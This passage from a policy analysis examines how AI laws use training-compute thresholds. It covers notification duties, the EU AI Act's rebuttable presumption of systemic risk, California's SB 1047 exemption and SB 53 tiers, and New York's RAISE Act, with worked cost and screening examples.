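The argument for notification is that nobody has to defend a compute threshold as an accurate measure of danger if crossing it costs so little. If lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations had covered 25 more companies, all with harmless models, the unnecessary notifications would have cost $67,000 per company, or about $1.7 million a year in total. That is roughly the price of three evaluations at the $500,000 assumed earlier. A legislature unsure which threshold is right could therefore choose the lower one at little cost if it turned out to be wrong.

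This argument works well against concerns about over-inclusion but poorly for dangerous models below the threshold, which escape any evaluation that would have followed the notice. It therefore supports setting the threshold low, but does not show that its placement is unimportant.

The argument also depends on notice being the only consequence of crossing the threshold. The American proposal came closest to this, although answering detailed questions about security and test results takes much more work than filling in a form. The argument barely supports the EU and New York thresholds, because crossing either can trigger full safety duties as well as the notice.

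### Unread files, leaks and borrowed powers

Notification helps only if someone acts on the information. The proposed American rule gave officials no power to delay or change a model after an alarming answer. The bureau planned to use the answers to judge whether the defence industry could rely on AI models and whether the government needed to invest or take other action. New York's office must review incident reports, but it was only getting its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A new state research centre at Binghamton University will support the office by assessing advanced systems and helping to review companies' safety frameworks.

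This objection is about staff and powers, so a better threshold would not answer it. It is a reason not to set the threshold too low, however, because 40 notices that an office reads are worth more than 400 that it files unread. An unread notice still has some value, because if the model causes harm a year later, investigators will at least know that it existed and whom to ask.

The details that make a company's filing useful to a regulator also make it useful to a thief. Complete answers under the American rule would have described where a company kept its most valuable model, how it guarded the model and which dangerous abilities its testers had found. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Federal law would have barred officials from publishing the answers unless the President decided that keeping them secret harmed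 national defence. New York exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from its freedom of information law, and directs the office to limit access to the risk assessments to authorised staff.

Making reports confidential by law does not protect them from hackers, and it can keep them from other officials who need them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing would make it less likely that a warning goes unread in one office, but every additional recipient is another place from which the reports can leak. Officials can reduce that risk by collecting less information. The American procedure allowed for this, because the first notice contained little worth stealing and the bureau could have limited its most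 sensitive questions to the models its staff were worried about.

The legal authority for the American rule was open to challenge. Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so the bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In its Federal Register notice, the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already use AI, so the government must know which models exist, whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. This reasoning supports a survey of the industry fairly well, but it is a weaker basis for a permanent quarterly duty on companies whose models are mostly used to write emails and software. The question was still unresolved when the order was revoked.

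A notification duty is more secure in a statute than in an executive order. One president created the American duty by order and another cancelled it about fifteen months later, whereas the European duty will last until the EU's legislators change the AI Act. New York's register also rests on a statute, but a federal law could override it, and according to Mondaq's article, the state's law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish to replace state AI laws with a national one. If notification is the first stage of a screen, the later stages cannot work without it.

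### Light duties that grow

A company that finds a short form acceptable might still object to it because it expects a longer one next year. New York's law gives some basis for this fear. DIGIT may consider additional reporting and publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency, and it can ask for more information in the disclosure statement. In September, before the register had opened, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. The American rule also allowed the bureau to ask questions outside the four subjects.

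Adding duties over time is a particular problem for the low-burden argument. A legislature that sets a low threshold because each mistake costs $67,000 has not considered whether that threshold suits duties that cost $5 million. If it later attaches those duties to the existing threshold, the 25 harmless developers in the earlier example would pay $125 million a year instead of $1.7 million. A threshold chosen as a cheap filter would then determine who bears heavy duties.

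The fear that notification duties will grow into heavier ones can be overstated. The text gives DIGIT power over reports and publications but has no provision on shutdown controls, so a kill switch would probably need another vote in the legislature. Duties should also grow if the notices reveal an unexpected danger. The legislature can allow for this by giving each new duty its own trigger, so that a threshold chosen for notification never becomes the test for a heavier duty without a new decision.

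### From a notice to a test

A notice can serve as a first filter only if it reaches officials in time and helps them decide what to do next.

| | American proposal | EU AI Act | New York's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer reports | Every quarter, covering the next six months | Within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition | By 1 January 2027, then every two years or after a material change |
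| What the state learns first | Planned runs above 10^26 operations, and large clusters | That a particular model meets the condition, with supporting information | The company's identity, owners and contacts |
| Further questions | Answers due in 30 days | The Commission can request documents and information | DIGIT can require more in the statement |
| Other duties for those who must report | None in the proposed rule | Full duties for models with systemic risk, unless the developer contests the presumption | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports |

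Officials need the notice well before deployment because a thorough evaluation takes time. New York requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model but lets the developer publish it on the day of release, too late for anyone to test the model first. The European deadline suits a first filter much better. A quarterly notice can work nearly as well if developers must also report any training run they decide on between notices.

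The notice also has to contain enough detail for officials to choose which models to test. The earlier example had 30 models above the threshold, 9 of them dangerous. If the regulator can run only 10 evaluations and knows only each model's compute, it may as well choose at random, and on average it will test 3 of the dangerous models. Suppose each notice also includes a paragraph describing the training data and intended uses, which lets officials set aside 15 harmless models such as the storm forecaster. Ten random tests among the remaining 15 would then reach 6 of the dangerous models on average, twice as many, and the paragraph would take each developer perhaps an hour to write. A developer might describe its model misleadingly, so officials should spot-check some of the models they set aside.

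Officials will think of some questions only after they have read the notice. If a developer reports a model trained largely on genetic data, for example, officials will want to know whether that data included dangerous viruses. The American proposal handled this best, by requiring developers to answer such questions by a deadline. In New York, the company's contact person is responsible for *receiving* inquiries from the office, but the section on registration sets no deadline for answering them.

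## Presumptions that can be rebutted, and exemptions for models above the line

Notifying officials that a large model exists does not settle what else its developer must do. A legislature that wants to impose full safety duties above a compute threshold without burdening harmless models, such as storm-forecasting models, can apply the duties by default and let developers argue for an exception. The EU does this with a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that follows from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 did it with an exemption that developers would have claimed on their own judgement. Both approaches use the threshold to assign the burden of proof.

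### Burdens of proof

A presumption lets a party prove one fact in place of another that is harder to prove. Courts in many common-law countries presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. The family can easily prove the absence but may never be able to prove the death. A life insurer that disagrees can bring evidence that the person is alive. In AI law, the fact that is easier to prove is a model's training compute, and the presumed fact is that the model has dangerous capabilities.

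Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the person deciding, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. A presumption can shift one or both. In American federal civil cases, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production. An insurer could then meet its burden with a credible recent photograph of the missing man, and the family would have to prove his death in the ordinary way. If the presumption also shifted the burden of persuasion, the insurer would have to convince the court that he was alive.

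A presumption that no evidence can rebut is a rule. English law "conclusively" presumes that a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime. Courts will not consider evidence that a particular nine-year-old was unusually mature, so Parliament could have set a minimum age of ten instead. Similarly, a law that conclusively presumed every model trained with more than 10^25 operations to be dangerous would make compute alone determine a model's legal status.

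The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be when someone has to show that a model lacks a capability. Suppose 100 models exceed a threshold. The evidence shows that 20 are dangerous and 30 are harmless, including 10 so plainly harmless that nobody would seriously dispute it. The other 50 remain in doubt. If every developer with a winning case brings it, the burden of proof has these effects:

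| What the law requires | Models under full duties |
|---|---|
| The regulator must prove that the model is dangerous | 20 |
| The developer must prove that the model is harmless | 70 |
| The developer must prove it beyond serious dispute | 90 |
| No evidence can release the model | 100 |

A legislature can turn a compute threshold from a first filter into something close to the test of legal status without changing the number, by requiring stronger proof to rebut the presumption.

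### High-impact capabilities and the number that stands in for them

The *EU AI Act* bases its legal test for systemic risk on capabilities. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the class with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Compute matters because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

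The 10^25 threshold is fixed until someone amends it, but the standard for rebutting the presumption shifts over time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that "the most advanced models" does not refer to a constant level of ability, and that the Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have been near the frontier in 2023 but might be well behind it today. As the frontier advances, more developers of models above 10^25 should be able to show that their models are not among the most advanced, unless the Commission raises the threshold, as Article 51(3) allows.

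A developer can contest the presumption without waiting for the threshold to change, but what it must prove is unclear. The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, to identify high-impact capabilities. The Commission had not yet specified these when it issued its guidelines in July 2025, so a developer had to prove that its model fell short of an undefined level.

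Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the choice of "most advanced" as the yardstick because quite ordinary models can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. Researchers who study systemic risk in finance look mainly at how institutions depend on one another, because the failure of a modest bank can spread if enough others rely on it. By analogy, a mediocre model that screens loan applications for hundreds of banks could do more systemic damage than a brilliant one with few users. Yet its developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the model is mediocre. Better evidence about capabilities would not answer this criticism, which applies to the law's purpose as much as to its threshold.

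### What a developer has to show

Under Article 52, a developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the developer does not demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof and loses if the matter stays in doubt.

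Under the guidelines, a developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, which would remove the basis for the presumption, or that the model has them but still poses no systemic risk. The guidelines cover the first argument in much more detail, and it is hard to think of a model that matches the best in the world yet could not cause serious harm at scale.

For the argument about capabilities, the European Commission expects benchmark results, either actual or forecast. It strongly advises developers to add anything else that bears on what the model can do, such as:

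- its architecture and number of parameters
- the amount of training data and how the developer selected it
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- the tools it will use and the length of text it can process at once.

When a developer contests the presumption, the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. A developer whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations should therefore have an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25, although the same presumption applies to both.

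A developer cannot remove its model from the class by showing that the model refuses dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view the risk remains and still has to be managed. If safeguards counted, a developer could use them to gain an exemption from the duty to maintain them, and then drop them. The exemption is therefore for models that are weak or limited, regardless of their safeguards.

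According to the guidelines, the Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word is not in Article 52, and it could move the law from the second row of the table towards the third. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that lost on this point could therefore challenge the Commission's reading, but the model might be obsolete before the court ruled.

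Timing makes the presumption harder to rebut, because developers must submit their arguments with the notification, which is often due before training begins. The best evidence, test results from the finished model, does not exist yet. The guidelines therefore accept forecasts, for instance from *scaling analyses*, in which developers train a series of small models and extrapolate. But Article 52 does not let developers contest the presumption again once they have real results. It gives a right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated on the basis of Annex XIII, a list of criteria at the end of the Act.

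### The duties while a claim is pending

Filing a claim does not suspend the developer's duties. They apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end when it notifies the developer. Until then, even a developer that eventually wins must assess risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

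This arrangement protects the public if the developer is wrong, and it discourages weak claims filed only to gain time. It also makes compute the sole basis for the duties until someone examines the model. The European duties are much broader than the temporary precautions Heim and Koessler accept in a filter, and the developer can't drop these duties until the Commission replies.

Before rejecting a claim, the Commission must let the developer see a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult the file. It must also give reasons for the rejection. These protections can help a developer challenge a rejection in court, but each takes time, and the developer's duties apply throughout.

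A developer that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the developer learns that the Commission relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, so a company that won an exemption for a weak model and later trained it extensively on computer code would probably have to return to the Commission, which could then reverse its decision.

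### Designation below the threshold

No presumption applies to a model below 10^25 operations, so the burden of proof is on the Commission, which must establish that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach in the European market, and the number of registered end users. Under the reach criterion, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can therefore take account of widespread use, which partly answers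 Hacker and colleagues. But the model must still be general-purpose, and ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues studied, apparently is not.

Duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of the designation. If the Commission instead designates a model because its developer failed to notify it, the duties apply from when the model met the legal condition, and the developer also risks a fine. Failing to report a large model is therefore riskier than contesting the presumption and losing.

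Six months after a designation under Annex XIII, the developer may ask for reassessment if it has objective, detailed and *new* reasons that have arisen since the decision. For example, if the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the developer can file a request from 1 September, perhaps showing that newer models have far surpassed its own. If the Commission keeps the designation on 1 November, the developer can file again from 1 May 2028. A developer that thinks the designation was mistaken from the start has no new reason to offer and would have to go to court instead.

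### No public test yet, and one from another law

The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and marks no change to the procedure. According to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers should file notifications and requests for reassessment through a secure platform called EU SEND. Neither page names a developer that has contested the presumption, names a model that the Commission has designated, or gives the number of claims.

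We can infer little from this silence. A model whose developer had successfully rebutted the presumption would be missing from the Commission's list of models with systemic risk, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons. Developers also had a weak incentive to contest the presumption at first, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines, only on 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

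The EU's General Court has, however, ruled on a similar presumption in the Digital Markets Act. That law presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards competitors and users, if it exceeds certain figures, including 45 million monthly users in the EU and either a market value of €75 billion or a high European turnover. The company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper, almost the same words as in the AI Act. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China, that TikTok had no wider ecosystem to lock users in, and that many of its users also used rival services. In *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), the court dismissed the challenge. It found these arguments relevant but too weakly substantiated to call the presumption manifestly into question, and noted that TikTok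 had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU. A developer contesting the AI Act's presumption should therefore expect to need measurements of its own model, since a plausible explanation of why the compute figure is misleading may not be enough. The parallel is imperfect, because the Digital Markets Act contains the word "manifestly" and the AI Act's procedure does not.

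### California's exemption by self-assessment

An early draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dated 8 April 2024, required the developer itself to decide, before training a model above the compute threshold, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

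Later drafts softened the procedure. Another April version renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and, according to the California Legislature's summary, authorised developers to assess whether they qualified rather than requiring them to. The standard of proof also changed in June. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that developers would have to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

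The California Legislature's draft of 5 June, the last to contain the exemption, let a developer claim it at two points. Before training, the developer could claim it if the planned model's general capability would be no greater than that of an existing smaller model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or of a model that already had an exemption. After training, the developer had to test any model without an exemption to see whether it qualified.

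The developer then sent the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, a certificate under penalty of perjury explaining the basis for its decision. The office did not have to approve the certificate. From then on, the developer was exempt from most of the bill's duties for that model, including writing a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down and certifying compliance each year.

Developers assessed their own models, but the bill restricted which ones they could exempt. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law only if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. An "unreasonable" exemption gave no protection. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests, and a problem counted as foreseeable if another developer of a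 comparable model had already identified it. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the market price of the training compute. The bill by then covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for any covered model was more than $10 million.

| | EU presumption | SB 1047, draft of 5 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The developer |
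| When the developer makes its case | With its notification, often before training | Before training, by comparison, or afterwards, by testing |
| What it must show | That the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one |
| Duties before the decision | Full duties once the model meets the condition | Full duties, unless the developer exempts the model before training |
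| If the decision is wrong | The Commission can reverse it or designate the model | Honest errors need a prompt report and a halt; an unreasonable exemption gives no protection |

The Californian design is much faster because developers don't have to wait for an official. But it lets them assess their own models, and they gain most from a favourable result. The threat of perjury charges and penalties might keep them honest about their tests, but a court would usually consider whether an exemption was reasonable only after something had gone wrong.

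### Why the committee removed it

The California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, objected that the exemption was too hard to get. Its objection appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The Chamber called the exemption a "catch-22" because developers had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train the model until they knew.

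The Chamber was right that a developer can know little about a model before training it, and European developers face the same difficulty when they contest the presumption before training. But it was wrong to conclude that the bill stopped developers from training frontier models. A developer without an exemption could train its model if it met the safety duties first and no unreasonable risk remained, and it could test the model afterwards to see whether it qualified for an exemption. A developer well behind the frontier could also seek an exemption by comparing its model with an existing one, without testing anything. The problem mainly affected developers at the frontier that wanted to avoid the duties from the start, and they had the weakest claim to an exemption.

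The committee quoted the Chamber's objection and added its own. Because the bill was based on the assumption that advanced models above a certain compute threshold were inherently risky, the committee saw little sense in exempting some of them completely. This argument is close to circular, because the exemption existed to let developers show that the assumption was false for their model. The committee had a better reason in its general defence of the bill, where it said the duties were not onerous. If a basic risk assessment takes little work, developers gain little from an exemption and may as well all do one.

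The committee approved its changes by eight votes to none, and the amended bill of 20 June no longer contained the exemption, according to the bill history on FastDemocracy. The same amendments introduced the power to update the compute threshold, partly because models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless once much larger ones existed. The committee replaced exemptions for individual models with revisions of the threshold for all models. Revision is simpler, but officials can then exempt a harmless model only by exempting every other model of the same size.

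Some supporters of the bill regretted the removal of the exemption. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the exemption and the compute threshold as two ways to target dangerous models, and argues that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, had expected models behind the frontier to qualify with minimal paperwork. If so, the exemption would have covered more models each year as the frontier advanced, without any vote or new regulation.

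The exemption would have let evidence about a model's dangers change its legal status. By the time the bill reached Governor Newsom, compute and cost alone determined which models it covered, although developers still had to assess those models' risks. Newsom raised concerns about the bill's coverage when he vetoed it (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

### A legal model at twice the European threshold

Suppose a European company trains a language model on statutes, judgments and contracts. It has 330 billion parameters and makes ten passes through one trillion tokens of legal text, so its training compute is about

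6 × (3.3 × 10^11) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

That is twice the European threshold, too far above it for a 30 per cent margin of error to matter.

The company should first check whether its model is general-purpose, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The guidelines give the example of a model that only transcribes speech. It generates text and was trained with 10^24 operations, well above the 10^23 that normally indicates a general-purpose model, but it falls outside the class because its tasks are so narrow. A transcription model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations should fall outside it for the same reason, and its developer would have nothing to rebut. However, the developer makes this judgement itself, and if that judgement is wrong, the developer will have broken the duty to notify.

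The legal model is harder to exclude because it has broad abilities, even though it was trained only on legal documents. Those documents cover medicine, finance, engineering and family disputes, and the model can summarise, translate, draft and answer questions. The company would be wise to notify the Commission and contest the presumption.

Its best evidence would be a scaling analysis. Suppose it has trained three small models on the same material, with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, and they score 30, 38 and 46 points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points. The full model will use 20 times as much compute as the largest of the three, which is about 1.3 tenfold increases, so the forecast is

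46 + 8 × 1.3 ≈ 56 points.

If the most advanced models score 90 (an invented figure), the company can argue that its own model will be far less capable. It can also argue that the model's training compute overstates its ability, because a model usually learns less from ten passes through the same text than from ten times as much new text.

The Commission could reply that the trend might not continue in a straight line, and that fine-tuning or access to tools could raise the score later. A harder problem arises if the model equals the best general models at legal work, because neither the Act's definition nor the guidelines settle whether matching the most advanced models in one field is enough. The Commission could reasonably decide that it is not enough for legal drafting, which does not obviously threaten public safety on a large scale. The same forecast of 56 points would be much less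 reassuring if the company had used software code instead of contracts, since a model that excels at code may also be good at finding flaws to attack. The company would probably have a fair chance of success with the legal model, but a poor chance with a coding model.

Even a company whose claim succeeds would owe the full duties from the time its model passes the threshold until the Commission replies. Assume that training takes ten weeks at a constant pace, starting when the company files its claim, and that the Commission replies after 26 weeks. The model passes 10^25 operations after five weeks, so the company owes the duties for the remaining 21. At the $5 million a year assumed earlier, that costs about $2 million. If the company would otherwise owe the duties for two years, at a total of $10 million, winning saves it $8 million. If preparing the claim costs $1 million, it is worth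 filing when the chance of success is better than one in eight.

### If hardly anyone rebuts the presumption

Critics can fairly object that when developers rarely rebut a presumption, the threshold in effect decides a model's legal status. Each feature of the European procedure has a justification, but together they discourage developers from trying to rebut the presumption. The developer must prove a negative, often before the model exists, and the Commission interprets the standard strictly. Meanwhile, the developer's duties continue and no deadline applies.

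A low number of successful claims can have several causes. The threshold may be accurate, so that few developers have a good case, or developers with a good case may decide it is not worth bringing. The guidelines allow a company to develop some safety measures once and apply them to all its models, so a large developer that already owes the duties for its best model may spend little extra on a harmless one. If winning would save it only $800,000, a claim that costs $1 million is not worth filing even if success is certain. A small company with a single specialised model has the most to gain, but there may be very few such companies with models above 10^25 operations.

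The Digital Markets Act also shows that such presumptions can be rebutted. In September 2023, when the Commission designated ByteDance, it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should not bring gatekeeper duties, although all three exceeded the numerical thresholds. Companies with better evidence could therefore succeed under the same law that ByteDance lost under. Whether they can do so under the AI Act will depend on how the Commission treats a strong claim, such as the one for the legal model. Accepting a few such claims would be enough to show that evidence can override the threshold, but if the Commission rejects well-documented claims from developers of plainly limited models, compute is determining legal status.

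Even then, the presumption would come closer to deciding legal status than to filtering for the many models whose dangers remain in doubt, because the developer bears the burden of persuasion. Better evaluations would reduce the number of such models. The legislature could also set a deadline for the Commission's decision and allow a new claim after training, when the developer has a model to test. Neither change would require a different threshold or exempt a model that anyone had shown to be dangerous.

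## Laws that pair compute with cost or revenue

American states have mostly limited who bears safety duties by adding a second number to the law, such as the cost of training or the company's revenue, and exempting developers that fall below it. A legal test that combines training compute with another measure is a *hybrid trigger*. It can cover far fewer companies than a plain compute threshold, and it is quick to apply because it only involves comparing figures. But like a plain threshold, it gives the developers it covers no way to present evidence about their models. The EU, by contrast, lets a developer argue that its model is harmless.

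### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold narrows a law's coverage if the two are joined by "and", and widens it if they are joined by "or". Suppose 12 companies have trained a model above a compute threshold, 30 AI companies earn more than a revenue threshold, and 8 companies have done both. A law that uses "and" covers 8 companies, while one that uses "or" covers 12 + 30 − 8 = 34. Drafters can also put an "or" inside an "and". For example, a law could cover companies above the compute threshold that have either high revenue or high research spending. Such a law could never cover more than 12 companies, because each must be above the compute threshold.

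Legislators who want to protect small companies apply the duties only to those that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Their concern is reasonable, because if full safety duties cost $5 million a year, the figure assumed earlier, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $40 million spends 12.5 per cent. Revenue is therefore a fair guide to whether a company can afford the duties, but a poor guide to whether its model is dangerous enough to require them. If a supermarket chain buys an AI start-up, the group's revenue may be a thousand times the start-up's, but the purchase doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

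In the earlier screening example, a compute threshold flagged 30 models, of which 9 were dangerous. Suppose a revenue test then exempts a third of the 30, and revenue has no connection with danger. On average it exempts 3 dangerous models and 7 harmless ones. Of the 20 that remain, 6 are dangerous, the same 30 per cent as before, so the law burdens fewer companies but is no better at picking out dangerous models. In practice revenue may have some connection with danger, since a rich company usually has more users and more to spend on improving a model after training. That would raise the share a little, but some dangerous models would still be exempt because their developers earn too little.

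### Training cost as the second test

The final version of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the cost exceeded $10 million.

Cost is an odd choice for a second test because it is compute multiplied by a price. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so the cost test would have been slightly harder to meet than the compute test in 2024. If the price halves every 2.1 years, the same sum buys about 10^27 operations in 2030. The cost test would therefore have worked as a compute threshold that rose automatically, about sevenfold in six years. That suits a legislature that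 wants to regulate only the most expensive models of the day, but it is much less suitable for one that worries about a fixed level of danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when chips get cheaper.

A developer above both figures owed every duty in SB 1047. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the developer had to have a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and, before release, assess risks and put safeguards in place, subject to outside audit. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, adds that SB 1047 placed duties on companies that supply computing power.

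New York's legislature also relied on cost in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's model for $6 million would therefore have had no duties under the Act, even though a leading laboratory would have had them for a small model it distilled from its own best one at the same cost.

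### SB 53's two tiers

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, replaced training cost with revenue and divided the duties into two tiers. A *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

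The lower tier's duties are light. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for reporting dangers.

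A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. It must include summaries of its risk assessments in the report on each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

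SB 53's duties apply without an official first reviewing the model, and reassuring test results do not end them. The state also cannot designate a developer whose models are all below 10^26 operations. In both respects, the threshold works as a test of legal status rather than a first filter, although the duties attached to it are fairly modest.

The law's few exceptions do not depend on evidence about how dangerous a particular model is. The law covers only *foundation models*, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The storm-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would fall outside this definition without anyone testing it. The state may also accept equivalent federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, but the law would still apply to developers who comply that way.

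SB 53 makes up for some of this rigidity by setting no particular safety standard and largely letting developers decide what their frameworks contain. A company whose tests find no dangerous capability can say so in its framework and will have little risk to manage. It must still write and update the framework and send its summaries, but these duties cost much less than unnecessary safeguards would.

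In its comments on a draft of California's 2025 policy report, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) advised legislators to pair compute thresholds with a broader set of tools: carve-outs, tiered requirements, multiple definitions and exemptions. California adopted tiers but no exemption based on a model's capabilities. Such an exemption would have done the most to make its threshold a filter.

### How the bill changed between July and September 2025

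An earlier version of SB 53 came closer to using compute as a filter, because it used compute to identify developers and let each developer's own risk assessment determine which models its safety protocol covered. In the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025, a single model above 10^26 operations made its developer a "large developer". The duties extended to all of that developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold, and the safety protocol had to explain how, if at all, the developer excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk.

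By September the bill covered only models that were themselves above the threshold. It encouraged but did not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The change looks more important now than it probably did then, because the July text would have covered the many 2026 Claude models that McCandlish places below the threshold, provided Anthropic had also trained at least one model above it.

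The revenue test changed at the same time. In July the committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold was $500 million and the bill had gained its lower tier, which together reduced duties for some companies and added them for others. A company with a very large model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July proposal but has the lighter ones under the final law. A company with $300 million in revenue would have had full duties under the July proposal but now has only the lighter ones.

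The legislature also gave up a faster way to change the thresholds. The July text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, taking into account whether companies could tell before training that the law covered them, whether the test was simple, and whether outsiders could verify it. All three criteria favor a revenue figure over a test of capabilities. In September the legislature replaced this power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. The department may recommend new definitions, such as one with a lower compute threshold, but the legislature would have to pass another bill to adopt them.

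Under the July text, if the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report this to the legislature but could not have brought those developers under the law. The drafters evidently saw that a small company could be dangerous and wanted legislators to decide what to do about it.

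Newsom objected to regulating by cost and computations when he rejected SB 1047 in 2024, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which determines coverage by revenue and computations. Since both bills used a hybrid trigger, the difference in their duties better explains his decisions. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about risk.

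### New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, instead of training cost. A company with $60 million in annual revenue that spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have owed full duties under the version the legislature passed in 2025, but it is not a large frontier developer under the amended Act. Conversely, if prices fall and a company with $3 billion in annual revenue trains a model just above 10^26 operations for $50 million, the revenue test includes it even though the cost test would have excluded it.

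New York kept some stricter duties, including incident reports within 72 hours and its register of large developers. But according to CSIS, fierce opposition led the state to drop mandatory evaluation by outside experts, and California removed a similar requirement from SB 53. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

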